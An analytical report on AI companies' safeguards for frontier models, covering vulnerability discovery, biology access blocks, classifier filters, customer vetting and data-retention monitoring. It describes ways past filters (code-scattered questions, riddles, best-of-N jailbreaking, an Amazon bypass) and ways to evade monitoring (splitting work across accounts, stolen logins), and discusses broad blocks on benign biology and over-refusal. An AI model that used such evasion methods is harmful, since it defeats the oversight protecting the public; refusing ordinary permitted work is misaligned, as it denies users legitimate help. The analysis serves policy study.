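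Stenberg's experience is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. That figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also counts flaws that had already been reported by someone else or that maintainers don't intend to fix. One project isn't enough to estimate how often the unchecked reports are wrong, but checking them takes hours, and Anthropic has moved much of that work to the maintainers.

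Models can write patches too, but this doesn't remove the bottleneck yet. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both with the reduced restrictions for vetted users, try to patch six complex, high-impact flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved, and often fixed only some of the vulnerable code. The researchers work for the password-manager company 1Password, and six difficult flaws are not a representative sample. Mythos might also do better. But a maintainer who accepted such patches without checking them could believe a program was safe when it was still vulnerable.

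Companies that repair their own code move much faster than open-source maintainers. When Anthropic first offered Claude Security, running on the public model Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers would need about 21 months to fix that many of the flaws Anthropic reports to them. Anthropic says this is because a company can repair its own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal process for reporting flaws.

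The complaint is therefore most convincing from a company that has programmers ready to fix flaws but no access to the best model. Such a company could still use weaker public models, which find many flaws but miss some of the subtlest. A better model for finding flaws would mostly add more reports for a volunteer who already has many unread ones.

Blocks on public models may do more damage than the restrictions on Mythos, because they affect every programmer. In July, anyone could ask Opus 5 to search source code for flaws. By October, its successor and Anthropic's other main public models blocked most cyber work, and the company was still trying to stop the blocks from interfering with ordinary secure coding. A programmer who wants to check a small project before releasing it is unlikely to apply to a verification program first.

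### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers have used very few of the flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck could confirm real attacks using only 2 of the 442 flaws whose discovery it traced to Anthropic, or 0.45%. According to Todd, VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 show attacks using 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Todd quotes a security executive as saying that attackers choose flaws by what they can reach and what it is worth to them.

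The low rate is weak evidence for VulnCheck's argument that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because defenders found these flaws first and Anthropic keeps the details secret until maintainers have had time to fix them. The rate also doesn't measure what attackers would do with direct access to Mythos. The restriction was meant to prevent that access, so few attacks should follow if the policy works.

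If attackers eventually used even 1.3% of the 4,458 reported flaws that still have no patch, they would exploit nearly 60. Many of the reports are probably wrong or minor, so the real number could be much lower. The share of flaws exploited is a poor measure of tail risk, because a single flaw in software that runs on millions of machines can do more damage than hundreds of flaws in obscure programs.

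### How long the lead lasts

Restricting a model gives defenders extra time only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. Anthropic has published the most specific estimate of when that might happen. In June, it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards. By that estimate, the models would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027, 8 to 14 months after Glasswing launched.

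This forecast comes from a company that benefits from appearing ahead of its competitors, and part of the lead is already gone. Opus 5, released to the public in July, was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though much worse at exploiting them. OpenAI has since been unable to rule out that Astra is at the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. Both companies restrict what the public can do with these models, so the capability has spread faster than unrestricted access to it.

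Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would make such restrictions much less useful. A person with a copy can remove its safeguards and run it where no company can monitor the requests. Anthropic's forecast doesn't give a separate date for open-weight models. Particle News reports that independent researchers used smaller, cheaper models to reproduce some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. This suggests the skill is spreading, but reproducing a known flaw is easier than searching a whole operating system without knowing whether one exists.

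The more flaws defenders patch before their lead ends, the more they gain from it, but even incomplete repairs can help if users install the patches. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a Mythos-class model could find, and its maker patches 80 during the lead. An attacker who needs only one flaw still has 20 to choose from, but many attacks need several. Mythos Preview, for example, took full control of a Linux machine by combining several flaws in the core of the operating system. If an attack needs three particular flaws, and each has an 80% chance of being patched, the chance that all three are still open is only 0.8%.

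Software makers with paid security teams have probably gained the most. Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them of high or critical severity. But the figure comes from a survey of some partners, and fewer than half of those said how many flaws they had patched. Open-source projects have gained less. At 100 patches a month, they would complete 800 to 1,400 patches during a lead of 8 to 14 months, compared with more than 5,000 reports so far.

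In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The same day, it began offering open-source projects free scans and help patching the flaws they find. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that from January 2027 the company plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws, down from the usual 90 days. A shorter period makes sense if attackers will soon be able to find the same flaws, but it gives overworked maintainers a third of the time to fix them.

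## Expert help in biology

Drug developers often have to study the things that make people ill. Anthropic gave two examples in August 2026, when it explained the biology safeguards on Fable 5. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Neither group would have had much use for a model that refused to discuss pathogens or toxins, but a model that discussed them with anyone could help someone who wanted a weapon.

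A contagious biological weapon could be harder to stop than most cyberattacks. A software maker can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and manufacture while the disease keeps spreading.

### Why drug companies pay

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a biological target to US approval. A company that finishes sooner can sell the drug for longer before its patent expires. If the drug earns $1 billion a year, three extra months of sales bring in $250 million.

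Models can save only part of that time, because a better model doesn't make patients in a clinical trial respond faster. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* also acknowledges that many delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science.

Drug companies are buying these products anyway. Jensen (2026), in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*, reports that the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk will use Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) names six research partners, including Bristol Myers Squibb. Customers for OpenAI's biology model include Amgen and Moderna.

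### How good the models are at drug design

According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic said at the June launch that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and produced promising candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a later test with laboratory results. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs, and two outside organizations checked whether the proteins attached. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. A laboratory that wanted five working designs would have to make about 10, instead of 33 to 50.

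Anthropic treats the virus-shell test from Dyno Therapeutics as a warning sign for dangerous viruses. Pharmaphorum reports that the company also concluded from the test that the model could do "simple but important tasks" in gene therapy research.

OpenAI published scores from Dyno's other test, which uses unpublished RNA sequences, so a model could not have memorized the answers. OpenAI compared the scores of GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology research, with 57 past scores from human experts. The model's best result in ten tries ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th percentile at designing new sequences.

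Taking the best of ten tries makes these results look better than they are. The highest of ten human scores picked at random would land around the 91st percentile on average. The model's tries probably vary less than the scores of 57 different people, so the comparison is rough. But the design result doesn't show that a typical try by the model beats a typical expert.

### Whether models help novices

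We can't tell from a high test score whether a person with little training could use the model to do something dangerous. The best evidence comes from trials that compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a small trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards off, scored 63%. Each group had about 8 to 10 people, and nobody tried to carry out a plan.

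Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, with eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with access to models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't getting all the help available.

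The results were very different in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without models on tasks that together resemble part of a virologist's work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of those with models (four people) completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without (five people).

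With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (less likely than without models) to 2.6 times.

These studies are consistent if models are much better at supplying knowledge than at teaching manual skill. A novice can get a good answer about growing cells and still contaminate the dish. This makes an attack by an untrained person less likely than the written tests suggest, but it's less reassuring about people who already have laboratory training. The models in the Active Site trial were also about a year older than Fable 5.

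Controlled evidence about experts is scarcer. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts, to see whether the model could match human specialists. The exercise is closer to a well-funded weapons program, but it still takes place on paper.

### What Anthropic concluded about misuse

Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the upper one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

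*Behold Mythos!* reports that in June, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. By August, Anthropic was saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere.

The company has a commercial reason to describe its models as powerful, but here it used that description to justify refusing customers. The description is also consistent with the trials if the attacker already knows how to work in a laboratory. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Such programs would have trained staff, so the poor results of novices in Active Site's laboratory are weak evidence about them.

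Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off scientists who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. The title describes this only as "possible" bioweapon research, which matters because a single biology request can make an illegitimate project look legitimate, or the reverse.

### Fable 5's biology block

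When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it blocked almost all biology requests and most chemistry requests, sending them to Opus 4.8 instead. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that the company worried the model could meaningfully help well-resourced malicious actors.

Anthropic used a safety classifier to block some requests. The company describes requests as ranging from clearly harmful, through dual-use, to clearly benign, and it meant to block the first two kinds. At launch, the classifier also blocked a wide range of requests that were almost certainly benign, as a safety margin in case it misclassified something dangerous. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology could all trigger it.

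On August 7, Anthropic updated the classifier to block fewer harmless biology requests. Its staff had rewritten the rules for what it should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then made new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

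Professional biologists gained much less from the change, and drug developers could have seen almost no improvement. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable" for professional research and drug development. In September, Anthropic described the 85% reduction more narrowly, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be correct if most people who ask about biology are patients, students and doctors.

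### Why Anthropic didn't wait

Anthropic says that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by "weeks or months". It instead chose a broad block so that people in other fields could use the model at once. It knew this would frustrate biologists, but considered that acceptable because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

The choice also made commercial sense. If Fable 5 earns $20 billion a year and 2% of that comes from biology, holding the whole model back for two months would cost $3.3 billion in revenue, while blocking only biology for the same period would cost at most $67 million.

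If the broad block works, the risk from biology is no greater under this plan than under a delay. But a delay would also have postponed the model's other risks, including those from hacking and unsupervised work, which the block does not cover.

### Access for professionals

Both companies let some biologists past the blocks after checking who they are. Anthropic does this through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced on August 27 that the first participants had enrolled. When Mythos 5.1 came out a few days later, only certain US organizations could use it. By November, life scientists could apply to use the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic.

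Participants get Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. Hawley reports that in June Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for these users and keep the cyber ones. The company now describes the biology safeguards as "more permissive", which suggests that it relaxed them instead of removing them. All the other safeguards stay in place, so a biologist who qualifies still can't use Mythos to write exploits.

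The program also covers the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, which makes sense because Opus has caught up with Mythos 5.1 on some biology tasks. On Anthropic's 24-hour test of protein design, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. Because Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with biology safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's, a biologist who hasn't been vetted probably has to use older models for professional work.

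OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, its separate model for biology, on April 16. It first offered the model only to selected business customers in the United States, then opened it to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) notes that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that companies use to train AI.

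OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for the preview, sets out who qualifies:

- The organization must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as improving public health or strengthening biodefense.
- It must have procedures for reporting misconduct and preventing misuse by its own staff, and must name one person who is accountable for safety.
- It must limit access to people with an approved need, and remove that access promptly when the need ends.

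The person who applies also has to pass a government ID check. Approval gives access to the specialized model. People without approval can still use OpenAI's general models, with the standard safeguards, and a free plug-in that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Approval doesn't make every use acceptable, and the organization has to keep its own controls against misuse.

A large drug company can meet these conditions fairly easily because it already has compliance officers and security staff, but a four-person startup may have to create the procedures before it can apply. Anthropic's offer to academics also gave unequal access. In August, it opened 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists, but those who worked in biology or chemistry could use only Opus models.

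### What researchers object to

Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the launch restrictions in a post that pharmaphorum quotes: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." The post also makes fun of Fable 5 for becoming "a bit dumb" about AI, a reference to the hidden limit on AI research that Anthropic soon withdrew. Someone who builds AI tools to study cancer could run into both that limit and the restrictions on biology.

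Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 handled about 95% of cases without switching to the weaker model. But a block that affects 5% of all sessions can affect nearly every session in one profession, such as biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers a less restricted service to selected institutions, says that the standard safeguards on OpenAI's general models can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

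Anthropic has also begun its own drug programs, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, and this gives its customers another reason to object. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that the company has built a laboratory near San Francisco for physical experiments, though a spokesperson said it isn't specifically for drug discovery.

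Anthropic used Mythos in its own protein-design work while it was still blocking life-science research in its most capable public model. It now has its own drug programs and also decides which biologists are trustworthy. If it competes with drug companies, it will have a commercial reason to delay giving them the same tool. There is no sign so far that this has influenced who gets access, and Anthropic has called an access program for scientists one of its highest priorities.

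### Life-science revenue beside coding

Anthropic wants biology to become a large business. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told CNBC in October 2025 that the company wanted a meaningful share of the world's life-science work to run on Claude, as was already happening with coding (quoted in Newsio, *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost*, 2025).

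Biology was still a small share of conversations in Claude's app in 2025. In September, Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, put scientific tasks at about 7% of these conversations and computing and mathematical tasks at about 36%. The scientific share includes physics and the social sciences, so biology's share was smaller. App conversations are a poor guide to revenue, because coding agents use far more tokens than someone asking a question.

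The heaviest Claude Code users on Anthropic's Enterprise plan spend up to about $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year. The rough estimate below starts from that figure and a guess at the number of scientists.

| Assumption | Life-science revenue per year | Share of Anthropic's $67 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 scientists spend $500 a month each | $120 million | 0.2% |
| 50,000 scientists spend $1,500 a month each | $900 million | 1.3% |
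| 100,000 scientists spend $1,500 a month each | $1.8 billion | 2.7% |

If Claude Code still brings in about 18% of revenue, as it did in early 2026, it earns $12 billion a year. On these guesses, life sciences earn 1% to 15% of that. To earn as much from life sciences as from Claude Code, Anthropic would need about 670,000 scientists, each spending as much as its heaviest coding customers.

Anthropic loses only part of this revenue to the block, because biologists can still pay for its weaker models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 at launch. If biologists moved all $900 million of work in the middle row from Fable to a model at half the price, Anthropic would lose $450 million a year. It would lose more if some of them switched to GPT-Rosalind, and less if some returned through the vetted program.

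### Why biology has such strict limits

Small sales can't fully explain why Anthropic restricts biology. Its models also do niche work with little demand, such as making a better map of Venus, and the company has no reason to block that. It restricts biology because it thinks the models could help someone cause mass deaths. It has also kept professional research blocked while trying to build a market among drug companies, which would make little sense unless it took the danger seriously.

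Danger can't be the whole explanation either, given Anthropic's much lighter limits on unsupervised agents and on its own use of AI for research.

The decision rule from earlier shows how the two reasons combine. Suppose that biology and coding each carry the risk in the invented example, that sending the work to a weaker model would remove that risk, and that all lost revenue is lost profit. The company would expect to save $1 billion a year by restricting either one. Restricting biology would cost $450 million, so the company would do it without outside pressure. Sending all of Claude Code's work to a half-price model would cost $6 billion, so the company would not restrict coding. Society would gain from both restrictions, because each would prevent $10 billion a year of expected harm.

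Anthropic's changes to its safeguards fit this pattern, though they also have an innocent explanation. In August, it fixed the blocks that annoyed patients and students. In September, it let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interruptions from its cyber safeguards. It kept professional biology blocked both times. A company trying to protect sales would start with the complaints that affect the most customers, but so would one trying to relax the least dangerous restrictions first.

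Growth in life sciences revenue would make the motives easier to tell apart. If biology brought in as much revenue as Claude Code does now, the same block would cost Anthropic $6 billion a year instead of $450 million. Vetting would then affect its profits much more, because approving a drug company would recover some of the lost sales, and each month of careful checking would delay that recovery.

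## Filters, weaker fallback models, customer vetting and data retention

Anthropic's filter on Fable sends professional biology requests to a weaker model, and the company lets some biologists past the filter after checking who they are. It treats hacking in much the same way. A filter stops many harmless customers along with a few dangerous ones, and a company must keep records of what customers ask to find some of the misuse the filter misses. If these tools worked perfectly, a company could sell nearly all of a capability and block only the worst uses, so safety would reduce its profit very little.

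### What happens to a request

Anthropic checks requests to Fable 5 for help with hacking in two stages, and then decides who answers:

1. A *probe*, a very small program, looks for signs of hacking in the model's internal activity. It screens all traffic.
2. If the probe finds something suspicious, a separate AI model examines the conversation. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks the request.
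3. In Anthropic's own apps, an older Opus model then answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Customers' own software gets a refusal by default.

At launch, Fable 5 had similar filters for biology, chemistry and *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic said the filters sent requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

A fallback is better for the customer than a refusal, but it leaves some of the risk, because someone who asks Fable 5 for help with an attack still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 would give. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, because the filter caught those tasks so consistently.

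The fallback model also has to stay weak in the restricted area while the main model improves. In September, Anthropic was still sending Fable 5.1's flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 had been on sale since July, probably because Opus 5 is much better at hacking. If the fallback model stays the same, each new Fable increases the drop in quality for customers whose requests are flagged by mistake.

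Customers can't adjust these safeguards. A bank, for example, can't loosen the filter for its own security team. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warns businesses that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of a safeguard they depend on.

### The cost of running a filter

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

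The newest version uses the probe-first design that Fable 5 later adopted. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it for a month on real requests to an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The share wrongly flagged was therefore at most 0.05%, and presumably lower, since some of the flags were probably correct.

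The new version needs 3.5% as much computing as the previous one. If the previous one still added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the new one adds about 0.8%, or roughly $2 on a $250 agent run. The cost of computing is therefore no longer a serious reason to go without a filter.

The new filter is also harder to get past. Attackers had beaten the older version by scattering a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles and code words. The older version checked questions and answers separately, while the new one checks each answer together with its question. In about 1,700 hours of trying to break it, testers found one serious weakness and no single trick that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. But experts outside that program had broken an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

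Fable 5's figure of nearly 5% is not directly comparable to the older filter's 0.05%, because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of requests. If an agent makes 200 requests in a session and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, nearly 10% of sessions will have at least one. The older filter also looked only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas Fable 5's filters covered almost all of biology and much of cybersecurity. A company can run a narrow filter with very few complaints, but it gets many more when it blocks most of a subject.

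### How many harmless customers a filter blocks

Dangerous requests are so rare that even a good filter mostly blocks innocent people. Suppose a million sessions contain 20,000 harmless biology requests and 10 harmful ones, each from a different customer. A filter that flags half of the harmless requests and nine of the harmful ones would block 10,000 innocent customers and nine dangerous ones, so about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

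Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in August. In the example, cutting false positives by 85% would leave 1,500 innocent customers blocked.

To apply the earlier decision rule, suppose that the weaker model gives no dangerous help, each wrongly blocked customer costs the company $2 in profit, and each harmful request has a one in a billion chance of leading to the $10 trillion disaster. A harmful request then causes $10,000 of expected harm to society, of which the company bears at most $1,000.

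| | Original filter | Filter with 85% fewer false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent customers blocked | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Harmful requests stopped | 9 | 9 |
| Lost profit per harmful request stopped | About $2,200 | About $330 |
| Worth it for society? | Yes | Yes |
| Worth it for the company? | No | Yes |

A more precise filter can therefore be in a company's own interest where a less precise one would be a sacrifice. This is the best argument that research on filters reduces the conflict between profit and safety.

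But a drop in fallbacks doesn't by itself show how many harmful requests the filter still catches. If the new filter in the example caught only six of the ten harmful requests, it would flag 1,506 requests in total instead of 1,509, and the company would report an 85% reduction either way. The company can measure the catch rate only by testing the filter on requests it already knows to be harmful. Anthropic ran such a test before the August update but published no catch rate.

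Fallbacks also become less frequent when a company loosens its rules. Part of September's 60% drop in cyber interruptions came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for software flaws. That change may have been sensible, but the part of the drop it caused isn't evidence that the filter got better at distinguishing attackers from defenders.

Filters that catch more harmful requests usually block more harmless ones too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that after Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its filter, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

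Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, partly to protect against such tricks. A trick that gets slightly past the filter will then usually unblock only these requests. The company says that the Amazon method is a trick of this kind, and that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

### Vetting as a second filter

A company can let professionals past the filter if it first checks who they are, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for security teams and biologists. These checks help most when the purpose of a request is unclear from its text. A vaccine developer and a weapons program may ask the same question about growing a virus, but they should look very different in a background check.

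A mistake in vetting does more damage than a mistake in filtering, because a filter that misses a harmful request lets through one answer, while an attacker who passes vetting may get months of answers with fewer safeguards. Suppose 1,000 biologists apply for access and two of them want a weapon. If the company approves 900 of the honest applicants and one of the two who want a weapon, most honest applicants get access, but one dangerous person also gets a better tool than the public can buy.

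Attackers can also steal an approved customer's login. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen or misappropriated business credentials. If 200 approved organizations each have 50 users, and attackers steal 0.1% of those logins each year, they will get into 10 approved accounts a year. Vetting can't detect this, because the approved organization itself is trustworthy.

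An AI company that vets an organization still learns little about each employee. An insider has a genuine login and a plausible reason to ask dangerous questions, and may know what the employer's monitoring would miss. OpenAI makes organizations that want access to its biology model responsible for preventing misuse by their staff, which helps only if they can do it well.

Some facts about users are hard to check. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

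Small users are more likely to be left out. If an application takes 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, it costs $2,000. That is a negligible amount for a bank that spends $1 million a year on AI, but it is more than a year's spending for a freelance security researcher who uses $100 worth a month. Forrester predicted that the first document shared by security teams about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts that get around the fallback. If Forrester is right, honest professionals blocked by a filter will have a reason to develop tricks that attackers can copy.

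### Why some misuse shows only in stored data

A filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread across many. An attacker might ask for one ordinary-looking piece of a program in each of 50 sessions, perhaps from several accounts, and assemble the pieces elsewhere. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that may become visible only across many requests.

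The same document describes another method, *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If a filter catches 90% of them and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten gets through 65% of the time. Even a filter that catches 99% would let at least one of 100 through about 63% of the time.

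Companies have less reason to store customers' text to catch repeated attempts than to catch scattered ones. A company could notice that an account has triggered the filter 99 times by counting flags, without keeping the prompts. When no single request looks suspicious, there are no flags to count, so a person or program has to compare the requests themselves. Stored text also lets a company look for earlier uses of a newly discovered trick and study harmless requests that its filter blocked by mistake.

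### The 30-day rule

Many business customers have *zero data retention* contracts, under which the AI provider stores none of their prompts or the model's answers. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of storage for all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Forrester, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, with no opt-out. Customers could keep those terms only by staying with an older, weaker Claude model. Nothing changed for people with personal subscriptions, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

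Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data or use it for anything except safety. By default, its staff could not read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system flagged something, and a log they could not alter recorded every access. The company would delete the data after 30 days unless it had been flagged or the law required keeping it.

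These protections did not solve the problem for regulated firms. A bank or law firm that lets another company hold sensitive data may have to notify all its clients and change their contracts. Some rules limit who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. A bank's own investigator may have clearance to read a flagged conversation that even a carefully chosen Anthropic reviewer is not allowed to see.

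Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models and that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt them. The retention requirement therefore deterred some of the customers least likely to misuse the models, although their logins may be especially attractive to thieves.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

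On September 1, less than three months after the launch, Anthropic announced a replacement for these customers. It had worked on the design with more than 100 companies and with a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or EFS:

1. The customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
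2. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a stolen login.
3. If the systems find something, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, though the cloud provider bills the customer for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now also has to staff the alert queue itself.

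EFS keeps most of the monitoring that the June rule was meant to provide and removes the main objection to that rule. It works less well when the customer or one of its employees is responsible for the misuse. An alert about a malicious employee might go to that employee's friend, or to the employee. A company set up as a front for a weapons program would receive a warning that it had been noticed. And if Anthropic's systems analyze each customer's data separately, an attacker with stolen logins at three companies could spread the work among them so that no single analysis would cover all of it.

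### What Anthropic gave up in the meantime

EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until it was. This meant it gave up storing these customers' text and checking it for patterns across sessions and accounts. Anthropic said in the same announcement that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse.

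Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's policy page for its most capable models, limits the arrangement to customers' own internal applications, though some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. The real-time filters still apply to all traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. The company later extended the arrangement to Fable 5.2, released on November 9.

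The gap lasted about 12 weeks. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described EFS as a public beta.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much risk this added. Eligible customers were probably among the most trustworthy, and many large companies monitor their own staff. But Anthropic had named stolen business logins as one of its reasons for storing data, and the accounts it stopped checking in this way were business accounts. It chose to sell these customers Fable with less monitoring than it had called necessary, when it could have kept them on older models until EFS was available.

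### How OpenAI's policy compares

OpenAI never required business customers to give up zero data retention for its best models. On August 19, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's related interactions. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a problem, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to share more.

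| Policy | Who stores the text | Automated checks across sessions | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's temporary arrangement | Only the customer, if it wants a copy | No | Only the customer, if it kept a copy |
| EFS with all options on | The customer | Yes | The customer's staff |
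| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with keys that only the customer holds | Yes | The customer's staff |

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two companies' policies, which did look very different in August. But OpenAI said in its announcement that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluated each interaction individually, so they did not assess interactions together. Anthropic's June rule had closed the same gap, and its September arrangement partly reopened it.

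The policies have since become similar. Customers who combine zero retention with Private Safety Processing must set up storage that they control, and OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention. OpenAI's system has one advantage if the customer itself is dangerous. OpenAI learns what kind of problem its systems found, even if the customer would rather hide it.

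### Which conflicts these tools remove

The tools work best when the restricted subject is narrow and few customers need it. A filter for questions about making nerve gas costs almost nothing to run and bothers almost no customers. Better training has also removed much of the conflict over everyday biology, since patients and students can now use Fable for most of their questions. Letting customers control the stored data has made safety monitoring acceptable to many banks, and loses the AI company few sales.

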